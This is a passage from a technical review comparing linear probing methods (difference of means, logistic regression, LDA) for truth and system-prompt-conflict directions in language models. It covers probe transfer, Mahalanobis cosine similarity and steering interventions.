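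Marks and Tegmark avoided the issue by using the plain difference of means whenever the test statements came from a different dataset. Their transfer results therefore compare the difference of means with logistic regression and with the unsupervised method of Burns, Ye and colleagues, but not with LDA. The difference of means did worse than the other two methods on LLaMA-2-7B and about as well on the 13B and 70B models.

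The training data mattered more than the method. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, regardless of how the probes were fitted. Average accuracy on other datasets also rose when the training set contained both statements and their opposites. Opposites help because a feature such as the close association between Paris and France goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

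*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports how well LDA probes transfer, and its conclusion changed between versions. The first version, from December 2023, used only addition problems. For probes trained on Alice's easy sums and tested on Bob's hard ones, the average AUROC was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for LDA. Mallen and Belrose concluded that the difference of means generalised best.

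The latest version has twelve datasets and reports how much of the gap between the model's mistaken and correct answers each probe recovers.

| Training and test data | Difference of means | Logistic regression | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | 69% | 68% | 60% |
| Alice's questions to Bob's, all difficulties | 76% | 81% | 73% |

The difference of means now leads logistic regression by only one point in the first row and trails it in the second. Logistic regression on contrast pairs is now the best method in both rows, with 75% and 89%. The original choice of task may explain much of the change. In the comparison across all difficulties, the difference of means is still well ahead on addition, at 92% against 76%, but it beats logistic regression on only five of the eleven datasets with separate results.

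Scores on a single dataset need careful interpretation because the measure divides by the gap between two AUROCs. On questions about capital cities, the difference of means scores −123% and logistic regression scores 108%. Mallen and Belrose note that such values can arise when the gap is small, and they average the AUROCs before dividing.

LDA ranks last in both versions, possibly because the covariance was poorly estimated. The first version used 4,096 training examples, while activations have 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and 5,120 in Pythia 12B. Mallen and Belrose don't mention shrinkage when they describe LDA. Without it, having about as many examples as dimensions is close to the worst case for inverting a covariance matrix. The results are therefore good evidence against plain LDA at this sample size, but only weak evidence against whitening in general.

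The choice of layer could also affect how the methods rank. Mallen and Belrose use the earliest layer where a probe's AUROC on the kind of data it was trained on, measured from 0.5, reaches 95% of its maximum. Different methods can therefore be tested at different layers. Supervised probes from the middle layers tended to track the truth in Bob's contexts, while those from later layers often tracked the model's wrong answer. A method whose AUROC peaks at a later layer is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to its inner product.

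In the Llama results of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the difference-of-means probe peaks at layer 14, logistic regression at layer 20 and LDA at layer 26. Comparing the probes at one fixed layer, or at every layer, would separate the effect of the inner product from that of the layer.

Their transfer results are another reason for caution about LDA's high accuracy. They trained LDA probes on one category of conflict, such as formatting, and tested them on others. Average balanced accuracy on the other categories was 0.50 for Qwen, which is chance, and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. Even when tested on the category they were trained on, the probes reached only 0.68 and 0.65, far below the 0.95 and 0.93 for all conflicts together. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that a probe trained on all conflicts can identify the conflict and predict the side that usually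 wins it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues give no such figures for the difference of means, so we can't tell whether it transfers better.

### Similarity to a reference probe

Researchers often compare two probes by the ordinary cosine between their weight vectors. Ying and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead,

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣ_tot v / √(uᵀΣ_tot u · vᵀΣ_tot v),

where u and v are the weights and Σ_tot comes from the data on which one wants to compare the probes. Since uᵀΣ_tot v is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the MCS is the correlation between them.

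The covariance appears without an inverse because weights and activations transform in opposite ways. Replacing every activation x by Ax turns the numerator into

(A^(−T)u)ᵀ(AΣ_totAᵀ)(A^(−T)v) = uᵀΣ_tot v,

so the result is the same in every coordinate system. With Σ_tot⁻¹ in the middle, the factors of A wouldn't cancel. The inverse belongs in the Mahalanobis distance, which compares activations with each other.

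For example, suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 0) and (1, 2). The second coordinate hardly varies, so the probes give almost the same scores. Their MCS is 0.98, while their Euclidean cosine is 0.45 and their cosine under the inverse covariance is 0.05.

Ying and colleagues tested how well this similarity predicts transfer on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using three models and four layers of the largest one. They split each target dataset in half. They used one half to compute Σ_tot and fit a logistic regression probe as the reference, and the other half to measure the AUROC of probes trained on other datasets. A linear fit of AUROC on MCS had an R² of at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, compared with between 0.06 and 0.72 for the Euclidean cosine.

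They also derive why the relation is nearly straight. Let the reference be the LDA direction, let S be its SNR and let s be the SNR of the transferred probe, both on the target data. For balanced classes,

MCS = (s/S) √((1 + S²/4) / (1 + s²/4)),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) when S is large. The AUROC is Φ(s/√2) for normal scores. Both quantities are S-shaped functions of s, and the two curves bend in nearly the same way. The table compares them with the line 0.5 + MCS/√π, which has the slope that the theory predicts at the centre.

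| SNR of the transferred probe | MCS | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The transferred probe can have any weights, so the formula also applies to a difference of means. On Llama, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the absolute Euclidean cosine between the difference of means and the LDA direction averaged 0.022 across layers, hardly more than for random vectors, and they describe the directions as geometrically distinct. The two directions' best accuracies, 0.81 and 0.97, correspond to SNRs of about 1.8 and 3.8 if the scores are normally distributed, and the formula then gives an MCS of about 0.75. This figure is rough because the two accuracies come from different layers, but the probes are clearly much more similar than the Euclidean cosine suggests.

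Overfitting makes the near-perfect fit less surprising. Each reference probe had at most about 4,000 training examples, fewer than the 70B model's 8,192 dimensions, so it can reproduce its training labels almost exactly. The MCS, computed on those same examples, is therefore close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. The experiment in effect compares two measures of how well a probe fits the target labels, taken on two halves of one dataset. The overfitting also explains the very large estimates of S, and makes the limiting formula fit even where the true S may be modest.

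The method also needs labels from the target data for the reference probe, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. The MCS is more useful for finding which probes in a collection behave alike.

The straight-line relation breaks down in four situations.

| Change | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance instead of total | Language model | 0.83 |
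| Difference of means as the reference | Language model | 0.79 |
| Small S (0.1 to 2), differing between tasks | Simulated | 0.67 |
| Positives between 0.4% and 50% of the data | Simulated | 0.84 |

With the within-class covariance, the similarity is exactly s/S, which is linear in s and so doesn't curve as the AUROC does. A small S lowers the slope of the line, to about 0.25 when S is 1 and 0.40 when S is 2, so tasks with different S need different lines. Unequal classes also change the slope.

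The difference of means, δ, also fails as a reference because a probe can look similar to it when both respond to the same irrelevant feature. With an LDA reference v, the vector Σ_tot v points along δ, so the numerator of the MCS measures how well the other probe separates the classes. When v is δ itself, Σ_tot v is weighted towards directions of high variance, whether or not they help separate the classes.

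The full covariance is necessary here. Using only the variances of single coordinates reduced R² from 0.94 to 0.002 on the general language tasks, although shrinking the full covariance with the Ledoit–Wolf formula made almost no difference. These results show that one should use the covariance when comparing probes, however their weights were obtained, but they don't show that one should whiten before fitting.

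### Intervening on the model

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change its activations along that direction and see how the output changes. The correct steering vector for both an LDA probe and a difference-of-means probe is δ, the difference between the class means, so steering with it can't show which probe is the better detector. Most published comparisons instead add each probe's weights to the activations, which tests whether the weights also work as a steering vector.

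Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would change the probe's score to that of the average for true statements. They then used these vectors to change LLaMA-2's activations while it classified Spanish translations as true or false. An effect of 0 means the model's answers didn't change, and an effect of 1 means it classified false statements as true as confidently as it does true statements, or the reverse. With probes trained on statements about cities, shifting false statements toward true in the 13B model had an effect of 0.77 for the difference of means and 0.13 for logistic regression.

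The difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression in all ten comparisons on the 13B model, but in only seven of ten on the 70B model. In the 70B model, logistic regression directions often worked as well as the difference of means when turning true statements into false ones. With the city probes, for instance, logistic regression had an effect of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for the difference of means.

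The scaling favours the difference of means, δ. If w is a weight vector of length 1, the added vector is (w·δ)w, whose length is ‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. For the difference of means, the added vector is δ itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median angle of 73 degrees between weights and pattern in LLaMA. For a probe at that angle to δ, the added vector is only 29% as long as δ, and its component along δ is only 9% as long. A probe's weak effect could therefore mean that the added vector was too short. Testing every direction at several strengths would show whether this is the reason.

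Mallen and Belrose used a reflection, which replaces an activation h by

h − 2[(h − μ)·w]w,

where μ is the mean activation. This reverses the sign of the probe's centred score. They also found that the difference of means affected the model's answers significantly more than logistic regression or LDA. But for balanced classes, the reflection moves the average positive example by −(w·δ)w, the same length as in the experiments of Marks and Tegmark, so this agreement is not independent evidence about the directions. In early layers, reflecting along any of the directions left the answers no better than random. In the middle layers, where the difference of means transferred best, the effects were fairly small. The best layer for a probe isn't necessarily the best one for an intervention.

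Balp-Straffon and colleagues varied the steering strength in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 on four of the conflicts, with 768 responses per setting, and counted how often coherent responses followed the system prompt. Without steering, 13.2% did. The LDA weights separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but adding them raised the figure to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic regression probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

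The LDA weights failed, as one would expect of a filter. The averaged weights are filters too, so their success is harder to explain. At a strength where the average of the four probes reached 39.5%, none of them exceeded 26% by itself, so averaging may have cancelled parts specific to single conflicts. The penalty may also have helped by turning the weights towards δ, the difference of means. Across layers, the logistic regression weights had an average absolute cosine of 0.069 with δ, about three times that of the LDA weights. The obvious comparison, δ itself, was not tried.

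Even a strong effect doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. On some datasets, these probes classified true and false statements worse than chance. Yet in the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from this data had an effect of 0.70 in making false statements look true. In the Spanish translations, a statement's truth correlates at 0.95 with its probability under the 70B model, so changing how likely a statement seems could produce much the same answers.

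The scoring method matters too. At one setting in the experiments of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the automatic check counted 27.6% of responses as following the system prompt, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops. In another case, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the steered model wrote in the future tense. The check counted the response as a success because it looked only for past-tense verbs and found none.
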